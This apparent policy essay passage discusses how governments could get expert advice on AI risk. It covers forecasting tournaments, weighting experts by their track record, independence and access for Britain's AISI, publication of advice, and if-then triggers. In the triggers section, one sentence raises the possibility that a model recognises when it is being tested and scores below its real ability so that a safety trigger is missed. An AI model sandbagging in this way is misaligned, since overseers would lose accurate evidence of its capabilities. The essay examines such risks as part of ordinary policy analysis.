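Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the summaries later. The panel can work this way because most of the evidence is public and the climate changes slowly. Full assessments come out every five to eight years, and few of their main conclusions are out of date when the next one appears.

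AI has neither advantage. Companies hold much of the best evidence, and even the annual International AI Safety Report ages quickly. Line-by-line approval would slow it further and let the countries with the largest AI industries weaken the text. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues therefore suggested dividing the work between a broad UN-led process and a separate, independent report on risks. Governments have since ended up with roughly that arrangement.

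Broad membership still matters, because Beijing could easily dismiss a warning written only by Western scientists. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* notes that most signatories of a 2026 expert letter from Stanford worked in the United States or Europe, and that China was about to host dozens of governments at its own meeting on AI governance.

### How well forecasters have judged AI

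All three models depend on experts who can judge the danger. The best test of that so far is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people. About half were specialists in various risks, and the rest were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years away. They worked in teams, explained their reasoning and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. Hadshar gives their median forecasts for AI:

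| By 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds. There are reasons to distrust the estimates in both columns. Only about 30 AI specialists answered these questions. Readers of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts in the tournament had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. Specialists are probably less influenced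 by the wording of a question, but nobody had tested that.

The gap between the two estimates matters less to a government than it seems to, because either would justify a serious effort. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, so the superforecasters' 2.13% implies at least 17 million expected deaths and the specialists' 12% at least 96 million. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

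By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the shorter-term questions. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would advance, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the specialists 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the specialists 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But over all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate.

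Later forecasts also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The specialists surveyed by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

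This is not a reason for governments to simply believe the forecaster who predicts the most dramatic change. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on jobs and economic output by now. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that the measurable parts had advanced at about 65% of the predicted speed, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

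A forecaster who foresaw faster progress does not necessarily know how dangerous it will be. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters have since moved towards the specialists on how much AI will change society, but that survey question covered the size of the effect, not harm.

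Forecasts are at least becoming easier to get. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. But advisers mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how much the danger would fall if the government required tests before release. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists these among the questions on which AI forecasters are still unproven. Asking AI systems how dangerous AI is also poses a problem, because they would be assessing a risk that they may themselves create.

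### Weighting experts by their record

When experts disagree, a committee can average their answers or have them argue until they agree. Structured expert judgment instead gives more weight to the experts who do better on questions with known answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the standard version in 1991, and scientists have used it to assess risks from volcanoes, melting ice sheets and nuclear accidents.

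For each test question, experts give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer, and a midpoint that they think is as likely to be too high as too low. With 20 questions, good experts should find about one answer below their range, nine in the lower half, nine in the upper half and one above. The calibration score is the probability that perfectly calibrated experts would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. To find it, analysts calculate

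2 × 20 × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where *s* is the share of answers in each of the four places and *p* is the expected share (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%), and look the result up in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by giving enormous ones. The weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. In this example, the information scores are invented:

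| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers below, lower half, upper half, above | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.97 | 0.105 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Weight | 82% | 18% |

B's ranges are narrower, but six answers fell outside them, compared with two for A. If A now puts the chance of some AI disaster at 5% and B puts it at 0.1%, the weighted estimate is about 4.1%. Counting A and B equally would give 2.6%.

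AI suits this method in one respect, because the field moves so fast that experts could predict how long testers will take to break the next model's safeguards, or how many containment failures companies will report, and learn the answers within months. But skill at such questions may not carry over to rare disasters. The tournament's results showed no sign that it does, so weighting participants by accuracy would probably have changed their estimates of AI risk very little. The method would still expose overconfident experts and require everyone to state a number, which the directors of Britain's AISI did not do in their November letter.

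### The case that the risk is too speculative

Some critics conclude from this that governments should not build institutions around AI catastrophe. The Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads* complains that governments have "regulated imaginary risks" that are unlikely to occur for decades. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) objects to the presumption that advanced neural networks are dangerous and need guardrails. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society slowly enough for people to adapt, and that drastic restrictions could do harm by concentrating the technology in a few hands.

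Nobody has a reliable probability, as the critics say, and the biologists' fears in 1975 were mostly unfounded, but these are much stronger objections to bans than to advice. AISI costs about £66 million a year. At the £1.6 million Britain was willing to spend in 2010 to prevent a road death, the institute would need to save about 41 lives a year on average to justify that. It could do so by cutting by 1 in 24,000 the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill a million people in Britain. Nobody can measure so small a change, but the calculation shows that looking for a risk can be worthwhile even when the risk is very small. Testing can also show that a fear is exaggerated, as it did for laboratory strains of *E. coli*. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to collect more evidence.

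### Independence, access and self-regulation

One proposal is to protect AISI by law. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a bill that would make it an arm's-length body and turn companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. Ministers have since moved it closer to the prime minister instead. Making it an arm's-length body need not cost much, because the government already pays for its staff and computers.

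The best objection is that distance from ministers would reduce AISI's influence. In Nature in 2014, Peter Gluckman, New Zealand's first chief science adviser, listed reporting to the top among his ten principles for advisers. Advisers who work near ministers know which decisions are coming and what the options are, and can speak bluntly in private. The American biosecurity board, which is far from the president, went almost two years without meeting. But Gluckman also listed protecting the independence of advice, and the two principles are compatible. A law could let AISI's directors keep their access to the prime minister and require ministers to tell Parliament if they dismiss the directors, cut their budget or block their reports.

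Legal access to models would probably make more difference than status. In September 2025 the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them to an Energy Department testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those who refused. Congress has not passed it. Testing would need secure buildings and expensive specialists, and a government store of models would attract thieves. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that AI is fundamentally different from earlier dual-use technologies because it is hard to verify (2026). Models are harder for inspectors to find than reactors, because a company can copy them or keep them secret. This seriously limits any international agreement, but it is less of a problem for a domestic law, because a large company has many employees who could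 report a hidden model, especially if the law protects them.

A cheaper approach is to have the industry police itself under supervision. Lawfare published a design based on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, and the Washington Examiner prefers a network of private institutes that would certify AI systems. The companies would pay, and they could recruit people the government cannot afford. A forum essay called *AI needs guardrails, not industry self-rule* objects that companies that profit from AI would be helping to decide how much risk is acceptable. FINRA works partly because brokers must join it and a federal regulator can overrule it. The United States has no such regulator for frontier AI, so Congress would have to create one first.

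### Publication, replies and dissent

Governments could apply Heather Hallett's recommendation of routine publication, or New Zealand's five-day limit, to advice on AI. The main burden would be the staff time needed to remove secrets. The main objections are that companies may share less if they expect it to be published, and that some findings would help hackers. Publishing a summary with a confidential annex would address much of both concerns, provided that someone other than the company or the minister decided what to keep confidential.

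Governments can ignore published advice unless a law requires them to respond. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, ministers must answer the Climate Change Committee's annual progress report in Parliament by 15 October, about three and a half months after the report is due. A similar requirement for AI would cost very little. But ministers can reply without acting, and AI can change a lot in three and a half months, so urgent warnings would need a deadline of days or weeks.

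Hallett also found that Britain's pandemic planners had too little freedom to dissent. Recording disagreement matters most for rare disasters, because a single summary figure can hide it. Suppose nine advisers put a risk at 0.1% and one puts it at 20%. A minister who sees only the median (0.1%) or only the average (2.1%) will not learn that one adviser is seriously alarmed. Publishing all ten estimates without names would take almost no effort. Ministers could then choose whichever estimate suited them, but their choice would be public.

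### Triggers and conflicts of interest

After the swine flu affair, Neustadt and Fineberg advised agreeing in advance on what evidence would lead to action. Holden Karnofsky adapted the idea to AI in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment on "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. Agreeing on triggers early takes little effort, and people who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if it appears.

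However, a trigger has to leave enough time to act. If the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every eight months, a trigger set at four times today's level gives 16 months' warning. If it doubles every five months, the same trigger gives ten. A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use might also score below its real ability, so that the trigger is missed. Advisers would therefore need to set triggers well below the dangerous level and review them several times a year. Companies would complain about false alarms, and some of the complaints would be justified.

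Conflict-of-interest rules are the hardest to design. The EU requires the members of its scientific panel to be independent of AI developers, and the UN panel requires disclosure. Chi Onwurah's questions about Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic raise the possibility of a stricter rule that prohibits some conflicts outright. A ban on advising the government while working for an AI company would be easy to enforce. A waiting period before advisers could join a company they had advised on would be more effective, but the government would have to pay them much more, and some of the best candidates would still turn down the post. An advisory body could instead hear evidence from company scientists without letting them vote on its conclusions.
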